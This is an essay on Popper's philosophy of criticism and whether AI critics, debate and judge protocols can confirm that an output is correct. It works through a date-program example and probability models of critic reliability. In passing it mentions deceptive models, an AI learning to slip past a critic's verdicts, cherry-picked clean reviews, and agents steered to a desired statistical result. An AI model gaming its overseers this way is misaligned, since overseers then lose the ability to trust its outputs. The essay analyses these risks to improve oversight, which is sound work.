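# Popper's critical attitude and the oversight of AI by critique: can criticism confirm that an output is correct?

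## Popper on criticism, and how AI critiques are used for oversight

Karl Popper (1902–1994), a philosopher of science, held that knowledge grows through criticism, as people propose theories, look for errors in them and provisionally keep the ones that survive. He also held that survival never shows a theory to be true. Researchers who work on AI oversight have one AI look for faults in another's output, or have two AIs argue in front of a judge, but they want to learn from this criticism whether an output that survives it is correct.

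Suppose an AI writes a program that counts the days between two dates, and a second AI reads the program and reports no bug. The program may have no bug, or it may have one that the second AI missed. The report would be the same in either case.

Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) encountered this ambiguity as a statistical problem in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*. They had AI models write mathematics questions for one another, answer them and criticise the answers, and they considered scoring each model separately on all three tasks. They dropped the idea because they could not tell from the record of wins and losses why an answer had survived criticism. The question might have been easy, in which case the model that wrote it should score lower, or the critic might have missed a real error, in which case the critic should score lower. They therefore merged question-writing and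 criticism into a single score.

### Why a counterexample counts for more than a success

Popper starts from the logical point that observations can refute a universal law but cannot prove it. A single black swan contradicts the law "all swans are white", but a thousand white swans don't prove it, because the law also covers swans that nobody has seen yet. In *Science*, the opening chapter of *Conjectures and Refutations*, Popper (1962) says that one statement about the perihelion of Mercury (the point of its orbit nearest the Sun) can formally falsify Kepler's laws, but no number of such statements can formally verify them.

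The claim that a program is correct is universal in the same way, since it covers every pair of dates that anyone may enter. Suppose the AI that wrote the date program treated every fourth year as a leap year, omitting the rule that century years are leap years only if they are divisible by 400. The program will still give the right answer for any two dates between March 1900 and February 2100, so a tester could try a million pairs from living memory without seeing a failure. But it will count two days from 28 February to 1 March 1900, when the right answer is one. That single error refutes the claim that the program is correct, however many other pairs it gets right.

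Popper granted the objection that the report of a counterexample may itself be wrong. People have to decide whether to accept such reports, which he called basic statements, and they can decide badly. But this is a separate difficulty, because whichever reports an investigator accepts, those reports can contradict a universal law but cannot establish it.

### The critical attitude

Evidence for almost any theory is easy to find if one looks for it, so Popper advised looking for evidence against it. He described the critical attitude towards our theories as a "readiness to change them—to test them; to refute them", and to show them false where possible. He contrasted this with a dogmatic attitude, in which people try to confirm their own laws and disregard refutations. He thought dogmatism still had some use, because someone who drops a theory at the first difficulty may never find out that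 it was nearly right, and because there must be beliefs that people already hold with some stubbornness before there is anything to criticise.

Popper credited the Greeks with this tradition of freely discussing theories, with the aim of "discovering their weak spots so that they may be improved upon". He thought the Greeks at first expected too much of the critical method, hoping it would establish certainty and help to prove their theories. He called that hope a residue of dogmatic thinking. People now have a very similar hope for AI critics, that a method for finding errors can also be used to certify that there are none.

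Popper summed up his wider philosophy, which he called critical rationalism, in the lecture *On Sources of Knowledge and Ignorance*. He proposed to replace the philosophers' old question of which sources of knowledge are reliable with the question of how we can hope to detect and eliminate error. His answer was to criticise the guesses of others and, if we can train ourselves to do it, our own. He thought self-criticism desirable but not indispensable, because other people may supply the criticism we leave out. On this view there is no criterion of truth, only criteria that may, with luck, reveal error. An inconsistency establishes that something is false, but consistency does not establish that anything is true. He made the same change of question in politics, where he wanted to ask how to organise institutions so that bad rulers cannot do too much damage, rather than who should rule. Someone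 supervising an AI of uncertain character could ask almost the same question.

In later work Popper drew the growth of knowledge as a line of four terms, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* reproduces:

P₁ → TT → EE → P₂

P₁ is the initial problem, TT is a tentative theory meant to solve it, EE is the attempt to eliminate errors, and P₂ is the further problems that the criticism raises. For the date program, P₁ is the task of counting days, TT is the draft, and EE is the review and the test runs. P₂ might be the problem of which calendar the program should follow, which nobody had decided before somebody entered a date in 1700, when England and France used different calendars.

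Problems of that kind arise when AIs check software. In *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026), AI verifiers wrote tests for programs that other AIs had built, and between 0.7% and 2.3% of those tests rested on a wrong expectation. Most of these demanded a behaviour that the specification had left open, such as accepting passwords with characters that cannot be encoded. Such a test doesn't show that the program is wrong, but it does raise a question that somebody ought to settle. Popper's schema has no term for a verified theory, and the process can start again from P₂.

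### Critics and debates

The aim of scalable oversight, according to *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026), is to let weaker but trustworthy overseers supervise stronger systems. The overseers may be humans, smaller models or groups of imperfect evaluators. Scalable oversight is needed because people alone cannot check everything that capable systems produce. *FindTheFlaws* (2025), a collection of solutions with annotated errors, points out that even experts often find it hard to verify an AI's solution in their own field. The model that wrote the solution may also be deceptive.

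Criticism looks like a way around this because checking an alleged fault can take less work than finding one. Marro and colleagues compare confirming that a 50-page proof is valid with checking whether one step follows from the step before. Someone who cannot judge the whole proof can often still check the single step.

Marro and colleagues rely on a slightly different asymmetry from Popper's. His is logical, because no number of observed cases can prove a law that also covers unobserved ones. Theirs concerns effort. A competent reader with enough time could check all of a 50-page proof. So when an output survives criticism, doubt may remain either because the claim covers more than any check could, or because nobody had enough time to check all of it.

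In the simpler of the two main arrangements, an AI produces an output, a critic writes critiques that each allege a specific fault, and a judge decides which of the alleged faults are real. The critic may also find no faults. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) simulates a variant in which a verifier model challenges a prover model, and an answer is eligible only if the verifier accepts it without revision.

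Marro and colleagues required a critic either to accept an answer or to provide a "witness", something a judge can check locally, such as a counterexample or a faulty line of algebra. The critic and answerer could then argue the point for up to five turns each. A panel of other models voted, and if the panel split, a human with a graduate degree in mathematics or computer science decided. Using eight models and 44 fields of mathematics, they obtained 1,819 answers. The critics accepted 1,201 and objected to the other 618.

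Marro and colleagues write that when an answer survives criticism, this shows only that it survived, and one of their own checks supports this. They took pairs of answers to the same question, neither of which anyone had proved wrong, and had a strong model look for contradictions between the two. It found them in 160 of 3,779 pairs, and at least one answer in each of those pairs must be wrong. The contradictions were concentrated among weak models. Between the strongest models the rate was at most 0.4%, which is encouraging, but this is only a lower limit on the undetected errors, because two models that make the same mistake do not contradict each other.

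In debate, the AI that looks for faults has an opponent from the start. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to train AIs through a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, with a human as judge. Suppose two AIs debate the date program. One defends it, and the other says it fails for February 1900. The defender replies that 1900 is divisible by four and therefore a leap year, and the opponent answers with the rule for century years. By this stage the judge does not need to understand the program, because the dispute is now about a calendar rule that anyone can look up. Competition is supposed to reveal such facts, including ones that a weaker judge would have missed alone. Whether the honest side can always win this way is a question for the theory of debate.

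### Who connects Popper with AI oversight

*Action Verification Through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (Oh, Heo and colleagues, 2026) draws the comparison explicitly. The paper argues that when an AI agent acts on a user's behalf, checks that look only for signs that an action is correct may all approve a mistaken one. An agent splitting a dinner bill, for instance, may confirm the amount and the guest list but miss that a guest cancelled by message. The paper's method, BlackSwan, is named after Popper's example. Before any action that would change something, the agent states what the action should achieve, lists specific ways it could be wrong, and only then looks for evidence of them. If the evidence supports even one suspicion, the agent withholds the action and drafts another.

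On the harder tasks of AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday applications, the agent completed 84.7% with this method, against 69.8% for the best rival. It failed the other 15.3% even though every state-changing action had survived an attempt to refute it before it ran. Some of those failures may come from steps that the agent never took. The method also let an action run if the agent had a suspicion about it that it could not settle without acting. The result therefore supports looking for errors as a way to reduce them, but it does not show that an action is correct because it survived criticism.

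Other researchers apply Popper's ideas to related problems. *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (2025) presents POPPER, a system of AI agents that test hypotheses by trying to falsify them with data. *Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026), a study of small models that repair their own code, found that counterevidence from running the code could help, but found no separable gain in accuracy from Popperian vocabulary or from a model's judgement of its own work. At least for models of that size, this fits Popper's remark that others can supply the criticism we fail to make ourselves.

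Oh and colleagues, however, write about an agent that checks its own actions, without a separate critic or judge. Extending the comparison to debate, and to critics who report to a judge, goes further than they do. Reading Marro and colleagues as followers of Popper also goes beyond what they wrote, because they treat correctness as resistance to falsification but do not cite him. Both steps are interpretations added here, and the researchers are not responsible for them.

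### Three things "confirm" can mean

Much of the disagreement over whether criticism can confirm an output comes from the word "confirm", which covers at least three different achievements.

Confirming an output can mean proving that it is correct. Popper denied that anyone can prove a theory about the world, but he made an exception for mathematics and logic. The exception matters here because AIs produce many proofs and programs.

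To "confirm" can mean to raise the probability that the output is correct. Suppose eighty of a hundred programs are correct, and a reviewer catches fifteen of the twenty faulty ones and never objects to a correct one. Eighty-five programs pass, so a program that passes has a 94% chance of being correct, up from 80% before review. A reviewer who passes everything leaves the figure at 80%. How much a lack of objections tells us therefore depends on the reviewer's record of finding faults, which people often do not know in practice. Popper would have resisted this use of "confirm" for scientific theories. He wrote that his case against induction applies equally to the claim that induction only makes theories probable. He called a theory's record in severe tests its "corroboration", and he did not mean this as a probability.

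Confirming an output can also mean permitting us to accept it for a particular purpose. Popper was more open to this than his reputation suggests. He saw nothing irrational in relying on well-tested theories for practical ends, since "no more rational course of action is open to us", provided that we stay eager to revise them. How much testing is enough depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A 94% chance of being correct may be enough for a program that counts the days to a birthday, but it would be reckless to accept for one that calculates a million pensions. BlackSwan's rule is of this kind, since it sets when an agent may act without establishing that the action is right.

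The question of what surviving criticism establishes has four main answers:

- On the strict view, which is closest to Popper's own, it certifies nothing beyond the fact that the critic found no fault that stood.
- On a view that the philosopher Deborah Mayo worked out in statistical terms, and which *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) sets beside Popper's, a claim gains credibility by passing a test that would very probably have exposed a flaw if there had been one.
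- Others hold that it depends on what the output claims, because some claims come with a certificate that settles them once somebody has checked it, such as the factors of a number, and others reach further than any check.
- The most hopeful answer, which comes from the theory of debate, is that an output is correct if even the best possible critic cannot defeat it.

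## The strict view that surviving criticism certifies nothing

David Miller, a philosopher at the University of Warwick who once worked as Popper's research assistant, denies that surviving criticism gives a claim any support. Miller (2007), in *Overcoming the Justificationist Addiction*, calls justification "neither possible, nor useful, nor necessary", and he means weak support as well as proof. He writes that a failed attempt to falsify a conjecture provides "no shred of justification for it". On this view, an AI-written program that has passed a thousand reviews has no more support than it had before any review.

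### Why Miller rejects justification

In a deductive argument, where the premises guarantee the conclusion, the conclusion only repeats some or all of what the premises already state. Miller (2011), in *Machine Guessing*, takes this point from John Stuart Mill and infers that the premises cannot make the conclusion any more secure than it was by itself. A reviewer might argue that the date program is correct because it handles leap years correctly and does everything else correctly too. The argument is valid, but anyone who doubts the program will doubt those premises, so the reviewer must justify them as well.

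The reviewer could argue instead that the program gave the right answer for a million pairs of dates, so it will probably give the right answer for the next pair. This conclusion goes beyond the premises, so the reviewer must also assume that the untried pairs resemble the tried ones. Pointing out that such assumptions have often worked before helps only if the reviewer already assumes that past success will continue. This is the problem of induction, which goes back to David Hume. Miller thinks that any principle brought in to solve it would be another unjustified guess, which could not justify anything else. He concludes that anyone who argues to justify a claim almost inevitably begs the question, by assuming what they set out to conclude.

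Criticism avoids this problem because the critic aims to contradict the assumption. In a *reductio ad absurdum*, the critic assumes the claim for the sake of argument and derives something that conflicts with it. In this way, the miscount for 1900 refutes the claim that the date program is correct. If the program is correct, February 1900 had 29 days, but the calendar gives it 28. The critic does not need to believe the program is correct, and the refutation is no weaker for assuming it.

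Miller extends this even to the rules of logic. One example is the absurd rule that any statement follows from any other. A critic can start from a true statement and use the rule to derive its negation. Because the negation is false, the derivation is a counterexample to the rule. The refutation is valid even though it uses the rule it refutes.

Miller's lecture *Critical Rationalism in Theory and Practice* (2007) discusses using a mercury thermometer to test the law that heated metals expand in proportion to the rise in temperature. The thermometer seems a poor instrument for this because it relies on mercury expanding as it warms. If the readings agree with the law, the agreement may be built into the instrument, but if they conflict with it, something is still wrong. Software tests can have the same defect. An AI may write tests for its date program that use the program's own leap-year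 function to work out the expected answers. A pass may then show only that the function gave the same result twice, but a failure still means there is a fault somewhere in the program or the tests.

Miller calls justification useless because people have to put a claim forward as a candidate for the truth before they can test it. If it passes, it is still a candidate, and he thinks they have gained "no more than psychological comfort". He also calls justification unnecessary because, as he understands reason, people can adopt any claim without violating it, as long as they give up the claim if it does not withstand serious criticism.

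By this standard nobody can justify Miller's own position either, and he accepts that. Popper had used the same point against traditional rationalism, the doctrine that we should accept only what argument or experience justifies. Neither argument nor experience justifies that doctrine, so by its own rule we should not accept it. But Popper then described his own starting point as "an irrational faith in reason", and critics accused him of resting everything on a leap of faith.

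The philosopher W. W. Bartley thought Popper had no need of faith here. If being rational means holding one's ideas open to criticism, people can hold that idea open to criticism too, and so adopt it rationally by its own standard. Bartley called this position comprehensively critical rationalism. It depends on separating criticism from justification, so that showing that a claim is unjustified no longer counts as criticising it. As Miller describes it, a person who holds this position answers "Why do you think that?" with "What is wrong with thinking that?"

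Bartley's separation would limit the objections an AI critic may raise. A strict overseer would ignore "Nobody has shown that this program can handle dates entered in the wrong order", because it is a request for justification, but would consider "It crashes when the later date comes first", because it alleges a fault. This rule usefully stops critics from padding a review with general doubts, but it also means that nobody can object to a program merely because it is untested.

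### What a strict overseer would do

Miller has written about AI mainly to deny that machine learning upsets critical rationalism, and the application to oversight here is not his. Suppose an overseer asks for three date programs. Program A treats every fourth year as a leap year, and program B treats no century year as one, although 2000 was. The overseer does not know whether program C is correct. A critic refutes A with dates from 1900, and refutes B by showing that it counts one day from 28 February to 1 March 2000, when there were two. The critic finds no error in C.

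The overseer would drop A and B and keep C as a conjecture. She can deduce very little about C. Miller holds that if a report contradicts one theory but not another, we can conclude only that, as far as truth goes, we should not prefer the first to the second.

She would also treat the two refutations as conjectures, since Miller thinks refutations are no more justified than the guesses they refute. If the critic had misread the calendar, she could reconsider A. She would keep inviting objections to C, probably from critics unlike the first one, but she would not count clean reports in its favour, however many she received.

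Deploying C needs more care than keeping it as a conjecture. Miller says that false theories mostly do little harm because people can discard them, but that some mistaken actions are irreversible. He therefore advises a piecemeal approach to practical affairs, and thinks the best proposals are those whose unwanted consequences people can eliminate. If C will help calculate pensions, the overseer might first try it on a few hundred, keep the old system running, and store every input so that staff can recalculate the payments later.

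This seems a sensible way to organise oversight, and it does not require anyone to believe that C is correct. But it becomes harder to defend when someone asks the overseer why she is deploying C at all.

### Why act on what has survived?

In *Rational Prediction*, the philosopher of science Wesley Salmon (1981) put this question to Popper's followers. He accepted that scientists may value a prediction because it tests a theory, and that for this purpose a false prediction can be as useful as a true one. But people also have to act on predictions, and for that they want true ones.

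Salmon starts from the fact that reports of past tests describe only the past, so to predict anything we have to add a general theory. Popper tells us not to use a refuted theory, but there are typically infinitely many unrefuted ones, and between them they predict almost anything. He advises choosing the best-tested of them, but he also insists that a theory's corroboration, its record in past tests, has no predictive import. In that case, Salmon argues, corroboration gives us no reason to prefer one theory to another for prediction. He objects that "no rational basis whatever has been furnished", not that the basis falls short of certainty.

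For the overseer, the future consists of the dates that users have not entered yet. A program D could agree with C on every pair of dates anyone has tried but treat 2100 as a leap year. The two programs would have identical records, but only one can be right about 2100. A tester could expose D by trying that year, but somebody could then write another program that fits the longer record and goes wrong on some other date.

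John Watkins, a colleague of Popper's, replied that if two hypotheses are otherwise equal and an agent has to choose, it is rational to choose the better corroborated one, because the agent has nothing else to go on. Salmon answered that the agent has other options, such as tossing a coin or picking the hypothesis with fewer letters. These may be irrational ways to choose, but that does not make Watkins's way rational. Popper similarly defended acting on well-tested theories by saying that nothing more rational is available. Salmon pointed out that if no method of prediction has any rational basis, someone could defend making predictions from fortune cookies in the same way.

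Popper then asked his critics to set aside the choice between theories and consider only a proposal to do something. He said that critics would attack the proposal with the best-tested theories available, and that it would be rational to adopt the proposal if it survived. He justified using the best-tested theories by saying that we should adopt critical methods that have themselves withstood severe criticism. Salmon thought this didn't help, because Popper's methods were exactly what he was criticising.

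The objection matters most when a decision is expensive. Norton applies it to climate policy in *The Rise and Fall of Karl Popper's Anti-inductivism*. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change wants governments to act on its predictions, and he thinks it would struggle to persuade them if the best it could say for the predictions was that nobody had refuted them yet.

Some of Popper's sympathisers accept Salmon's conclusion and give up Popper's advice. Frederick (2020), in *Falsificationism and the Pragmatic Problem of Induction*, argues that rationality permits us to act either on the best-tested theory or against it. Scientists act against a theory whenever they try to refute it. Galileo built a telescope although the most advanced optics of his day ruled one out, and Edison made an electric light that scientific opinion held to be impossible. Frederick adds that someone can try to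 refute the law of free fall without jumping out of a tenth-storey window. His position is consistent, but an overseer deciding whether to deploy C, deploy D or wait would learn from it only that rationality does not require her to follow the best-tested theory.

### Whether survivors are nearer the truth

Popper hoped that criticism takes us nearer to the truth even when none of our theories is true. He called this nearness verisimilitude, or truthlikeness, and treated success in tests as an indication of it, not just a record of past tests. An overseer might well hope for the same progress from an AI that repairs its program after each round of criticism. Each version may be closer to correct than the one before, which would be some reason to use the latest.

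Popper's definition compares what two theories imply. Each theory has a set of true consequences and a set of false ones. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out, theory Y is closer to the truth than theory X if

true(X) ⊆ true(Y) and false(Y) ⊆ false(X),

where at least one of the two sets on the left is smaller than the set on its right. In other words, Y must keep all the truths of X without adding any falsehood, and it must either add a truth or remove a falsehood.

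In 1974 Miller and Pavel Tichý proved independently that no false theory can meet this condition. The proof begins with a false theory Y, which must imply some false statement *f*. If Y implies a truth *t* that X does not, then Y also implies "*f* and *t*", which is false. X does not imply this statement because it does not imply *t*, so Y has added a falsehood along with the truth. If instead X implies a falsehood *g* that Y does not, then X also implies "if *f*, then *g*", which is true in standard logic because *f* is false. Y cannot imply this statement, since Y implies *f* and would then imply *g* as well. So Y has lost a truth along with the falsehood.

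This was a serious failure, because Popper mainly wanted the idea for comparing false theories. It doesn't show that the idea is empty, but the two refuted programs suggest why it is hard to define. Which program is closer to correct depends on what people will use it for. In every 400 years, A gets three leap years wrong and B only one, so B looks closer by that count. But between March 1900 and February 2100, A makes no mistakes, while B counts one day too few in every interval that spans 29 February 2000.

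Popper moved in this direction himself. He admitted his mistake and suggested that nearness to the truth may have to be relative to a problem. Miller (2014), in *Some Hard Questions for Critical Rationalism*, prefers to start from a measure of distance between statements. He defines the truthlikeness of a hypothesis *h* as

v(h) = 1 − d(h, T),

where T is the whole truth and d is the distance, with a maximum of 1. He thinks logicians understand the subject much better than they did in 1974, but that there is "a long long way to go". More importantly for Salmon's question, he says that when one false theory appears closer to the truth than another, the appearance is itself only a conjecture, and evidence has no clear control over it. So an overseer could not use it to justify deploying the latest version.

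### Miller's reply and the decision to deploy

Miller himself replies to Salmon that people use theories to eliminate courses of action, and do not act on the basis of theories at all. In Miller's account, critics in practical life attack individual designs, recipes and proposals, so the more unrefuted laws we have, the fewer options remain. Miller (2023), in *Putting Science to Work*, calls this science's great service to technology, because it saves engineers the labor of testing proposals that could never have worked.

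I think the change from theories to proposals is an improvement, and program A shows why.

The critic has refuted A as a program, but A's mistake about 1900 is no objection to using it for the pensions of people alive today, who were all born later. B would miscount for most of them. Waiting another month is also a proposal, and critics can object that pensioners would go unpaid.

But the reply does not remove Salmon's difficulty. A critic who objects to using B assumes that B will behave next week as it did in the test, and Miller cannot give a reason for this assumption either. The reply also does not deal with options that nobody has examined. Miller imagines someone with a headache who can take aspirin, which has a good record, or mackerel and marmalade macaroons, which nobody has tried. He does not say the patient should reject the aspirin, but he finds nothing in critical rationalism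 that requires rejecting the macaroons either. He advises criticising all the alternatives as severely as possible, and suspects that biochemistry would rule out the macaroons. An overseer with enough time could criticise an unexamined program in the same way. If she has to decide today, the program may have no known faults only because nobody has looked for them.

Miller finds statistical evidence harder to deal with. Suppose thorough trials show that aspirin clears 99% of headaches and macaroons clear 2%. He finds it difficult to say whether taking the macaroons would be irrational, because today's headache may be among the 2%. Overseers often have only this kind of knowledge. They may know that 94% of the programs that pass a certain review are correct, but they cannot deduce from this whether the program in front of them is correct.

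Miller tentatively proposes a solution based on insurance. A traveller who insures a suitcase against loss can plan as though it will arrive, because the insurer will compensate her if it does not. She could in principle insure against its safe arrival instead, but that would cost more, since most suitcases arrive. A prudent traveller buys the cheaper policy and so plans on the more frequent outcome. But that policy is cheaper only because the insurer expects suitcases to keep arriving about as often as before, so the traveller avoids making an inductive inference only by relying on the insurer's. Miller admits to "grave doubts" about the argument and ends the lecture by asking his audience to explain what is wrong with it.

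Alan Musgrave, another of Popper's former research assistants, thinks critical rationalists should let some justification back in. He agrees with Miller that nobody can justify a proposition, but thinks people can justify policies, including policies about what to believe. Without reasonable belief, he wrote in 1989, Miller's "so-called 'critical rationalism' is another name for irrationalism". Miller replies that Musgrave admits that rationally adopting his own approach involves circularity, the kind of trouble that led Popper to abandon traditional rationalism. Miller also cites the philosopher Fred D'Agostino, who suggested that science may be rational because scientists conduct their disputes within shared rules. On this account, rationality lies in how people treat objections, and they can judge for themselves what to believe.

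Schramm, in *Methodological Objectivism and Critical Rationalist ‘Induction’*, thinks critical rationalists have to choose between following Miller, which leaves them with no solution to the problem of induction, and following Musgrave, which makes them inductivists of a sort. Miller's defenders can fairly answer that the inductivists have no solution either. *Criticism of Salmon on Popper* (2010), a post on a critical rationalist blog, argues that Salmon never refuted Popper's case against induction. Frederick says that we may well want theories we know we can rely on, but that we would be deluding ourselves if we thought we could have them.

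Miller still offers some practical help to an overseer who must decide today. She can criticise the plan for deploying C as well as C itself, and choose a version of the plan that she can undo. But if she runs out of time and must choose between C, which ten critics have attacked without success, and a program that nobody has examined, she will surely choose C. On Miller's view, she cannot give the ten failed attacks as her reason. In *Some Hard Questions for Critical Rationalism*, he grants that common sense recommends the examined option, asks whether someone with his views can endorse that judgement, and calls this perhaps the most difficult question they face.

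## The view that surviving a severe test is evidence of correctness

Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics at Virginia Tech, would accept the ten failed attacks as the overseer's reason for choosing program C, as long as those attacks would probably have exposed a fault if C had one. If each of the ten critics ran C on every century year, the overseer has a good reason to choose it, at least as far as century years are concerned, but she has almost none if they only skimmed the code.

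### Popper's demand for risky tests

Popper held something close to this view. He thought a theory earns corroboration only from risky predictions, which we would have expected to fail if we had never heard of the theory. His example was Einstein's general theory of relativity, which implied that the Sun deflects starlight. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the dominant Newtonian physics made the predicted result highly improbable. The astronomers who measured the deflection in 1919 could therefore easily have refuted Einstein.

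The more content a theory has, the more ways it can be wrong, and the less probable it is. Popper concluded that scientists should not aim for probable theories. A program that answers "at least one day" when asked for the time between any two different dates will never be wrong, but its answer is too vague to be useful.

In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1959), Popper offered formulas for the degree of corroboration, but warned that they measure it only if the evidence comes from "our sincere efforts to overthrow" the theory. He thought nobody could express that sincerity in a formula.

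Salmon's objection that a record of past tests gives no guidance about the future applies to all of this. Norton adds that calling a prediction risky already relies on induction, because we must judge what we should have expected without the theory. Popper denied that we have any grounds for such expectations.

### Mayo's severity requirement

Mayo (2025), in *Severe Testing*, credits Popper with the word "severity" but says that he never worked the idea out adequately. On her account, data support a hypothesis H only if two conditions hold:

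- (S1) H agrees with the data, so that it passes the test.
- (S2) With high probability, H would not have passed so well if it were false.

Suppose the tester who tries a million pairs of dates from living memory finds that every answer is right. This is a severe test for the error of counting both the first day and the last, and strong evidence that the error is absent, because it would have made almost every answer wrong. But the run doesn't test whether the program mishandles February 1900, since that error wouldn't have affected any of the answers. Mayo calls this second situation BENT, short for "bad evidence, no test".

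Popper's own condition was weaker, requiring only that the theory's existing rivals fail to predict the result. Mayo (2006), in *Critical Rationalism and Its Failure to Withstand Critical Scrutiny*, objects that the result could still be probable if the theory is false, because "false" also covers alternatives that nobody has thought of. A theory can be the best tested so far because it was the first that anyone proposed. By that standard, a program that one critic has skimmed counts as better tested than any program that nobody has read. Sincere effort isn't enough either, because a critic may try hard and still lack the skill to find the fault.

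In that chapter, Mayo argues against Musgrave, who thinks it reasonable to believe whatever has best survived serious criticism. She replies that a policy for sorting claims is only as good as its ability to separate true claims from false ones, and that Musgrave gives no evidence that his policy can do this.

Popper could not have supplied evidence that a test is severe without giving up part of his philosophy. A severe test is one that reliably exposes faults, and he denied that anyone could justify calling a method reliable. In her book's chapter *Falsification, Pseudoscience, Induction* (2018), Mayo accepts the consequence he avoided, describing severe testing as a form of induction and calling a claim that passes "warranted". She also reports that Popper once wrote to her, "I regret not studying statistics".

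She deals with the unlimited supply of alternatives by asking narrow questions and using tests that would fail in different ways. Her example is kuru, a fatal brain disease that spread among the Fore people of New Guinea through funeral cannibalism. Biologists believed that every infectious agent contains nucleic acid, the material of genes, but the agent behind kuru seemed to be a protein alone. Ultraviolet light, boiling and hospital disinfectants, which kill viruses and bacteria, did not eradicate it, but substances known to destroy proteins did deactivate it. If the agent had contained nucleic acid, at least one of the first group of treatments should have worked. Researchers could therefore conclude that it did not, without listing every possible theory of the disease.

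This gives the overseer the kind of reason that Miller would not allow her, but she has to know how her critics behave when a program is faulty. One way to find out is to plant faults and count how many the critics catch. İşcan (2026), in *Selection Without Signal, Recovery Through Expression*, proves how many trials such a claim needs. If no failures occur in *n* independent trials, the highest failure rate still compatible with that record, at confidence 1 − δ, is

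1 − δ^(1/n).

İşcan applies the bound to the harm that filters do to working code, but it applies equally to a critic's misses. To claim with 90% confidence that a critic misses at most 5% of faults, a tester must plant at least 45 faults, and the critic must catch them all. A 1% limit requires 230. The planted faults must also resemble real ones, which may be harder to achieve.

İşcan's experiment suggests that a test can easily look severe without being so. He tried 26 methods of selecting, checking or repairing programs from small AI models (up to about 1.5 billion parameters). Several of these methods tried to fail each program with the hardest test they could construct. None of the 26 did better than returning the first program that passed the visible tests. On 16 of 30 hard tasks, the model had produced no correct program in sixteen attempts, so no test could have selected one. About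 83% of the model's real bugs broke none of the general rules that such a test can safely apply, for example that swapping two dates must not change the number of days between them.

### Where Mayo parts from the Bayesians

Bayesians assign a probability to a hypothesis and revise it as evidence arrives. For Mayo, severity measures how well a test has probed a claim, and a well-probed claim need not be a probable one. Her 2025 paper mainly criticises a popular Bayesian tool, the Bayes factor, which compares how probable the data are under two hypotheses:

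Pr(data; H₁) / Pr(data; H₀).

One complaint is that the two hypotheses may leave out most of the possibilities. If H₀ is "all swans are black" and H₁ is "90% of swans are white", a single white swan makes the ratio infinite in favour of H₁. But that swan is very little evidence that the figure is 90% rather than 30%.

Mayo also objects that the Bayes factor does not reflect how researchers obtained the data. It is the same whether they planned their sample size or kept collecting until they liked the result, and whether they thought of H₁ before or after seeing the data. Many Bayesians defend this because they hold that, once the data are in, the ratio contains all the evidence. Mayo thinks this approach overlooks the habits that have produced so many findings other scientists cannot reproduce.

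AI agents make those habits easier. Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, gave two agents the same American health survey. They told one to find that people with more vitamin D are less depressed, and the other to find no correlation. Both succeeded, using choices that an epidemiologist could defend. The first reported a small negative association with a p-value of 0.0006, meaning that chance alone would produce a result at least that strong about six times in ten thousand. The second reported an effect of almost zero, with a p-value of 0.855. The first result looks like much weaker evidence once we know that the agent was free to adjust its analysis to get such a figure. A Bayesian who knows about the instruction can reach the same verdict by counting it as part of the evidence, but a Bayes factor calculated from the final analysis alone leaves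 it out.

The same temptation arises in AI oversight. Suppose a critic catches a faulty program 70% of the time, and a developer runs the review twenty times and submits only a clean report. If the reviews are independent, a faulty program has a more than 99.9% chance of getting at least one clean report, so the overseer needs to know how many reviews the developer ran.

### How far a pass raises the probability

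Mayo does not usually assign probabilities to hypotheses, but she makes an exception when the thing in question varies at random and has its own frequency. AI outputs often fit this exception. If an AI writes thousands of programs, people can thoroughly check a random sample and estimate what share of all the programs is correct.

Let *p* be the share of outputs that are correct before review, *r* the chance that the critic finds a fault in a faulty output, and *f* the chance that review rejects a correct one. An output can pass in two ways. It can be correct and escape a false objection, which happens in a share p(1 − f) of all cases, or it can be faulty and escape detection, which happens in a share (1 − p)(1 − r). The probability that an output is correct, given that it passed, is the first share divided by the sum of the two:

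P(correct | pass) = p(1 − f) / [p(1 − f) + (1 − p)(1 − r)].

In an illustrative example, a critic rejects 70% of faulty programs (r = 0.7) and 10% of correct ones (f = 0.1). If 800 of 1,000 programs are correct (p = 0.8), the critic passes 720 correct programs and 60 faulty ones, so about 92% of those that pass are correct. On a harder task, where only 200 of the 1,000 are correct (p = 0.2), the same critic passes 180 correct programs and 240 faulty ones, so only about 43% of those that pass are correct.

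The critic is equally good in both cases. A pass multiplies the odds of correctness by (1 − f)/(1 − r), which here is 0.9/0.3, or 3. The odds rise from 4:1 to 12:1 on the easy task and from 1:4 to 3:4 on the hard one. If r equals f, the critic objects to good and bad outputs equally often, so a pass leaves the odds unchanged.

Mayo could fairly say that the programs in both batches have faced the same test, so they are equally well tested. But an overseer deciding whether to deploy one needs to know whether the figure is 92% or 43%, which depends on *p* as well as the critic's record. She also has to assume that the record still applies, which it may not if the AI has learned what gets through from the critic's past verdicts.

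### When critics share a blind spot

More critics should help, and if their misses are independent, the share of faulty outputs that all of them miss falls quickly as critics are added. Suppose for simplicity that the critics never reject a correct output (f = 0) and that each misses 30% of the faulty ones. Two critics will then both miss 9% of the faulty outputs, and ten will all miss about six in a million.

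Critics that resemble one another may miss the same things, however. Let *b* be the share of faulty outputs that every critic misses, however many critics there are. Then even an unlimited number of clean reports raises the probability only to

p / [p + (1 − p)b].

With b = 0.05, the limit is about 0.99 if p = 0.8 and about 0.83 if p = 0.2. The table shows how quickly the probability approaches this limit when p = 0.2. Each critic alone still misses 30% of the faulty outputs, but in the right-hand column 5% of the faulty outputs can't be detected by any critic.

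| Critics who all pass the output (p = 0.2) | P(correct), independent misses | P(correct), 5% blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| 10 | above 0.999 | 0.83 |

After the fifth critic, further reviews from the same group add almost nothing. A different kind of critic that could detect some of the 5% would add more than a hundred more critics from that group. For real AI critics, the value of *b* depends on how much their misses overlap, and experiments are needed to measure it.

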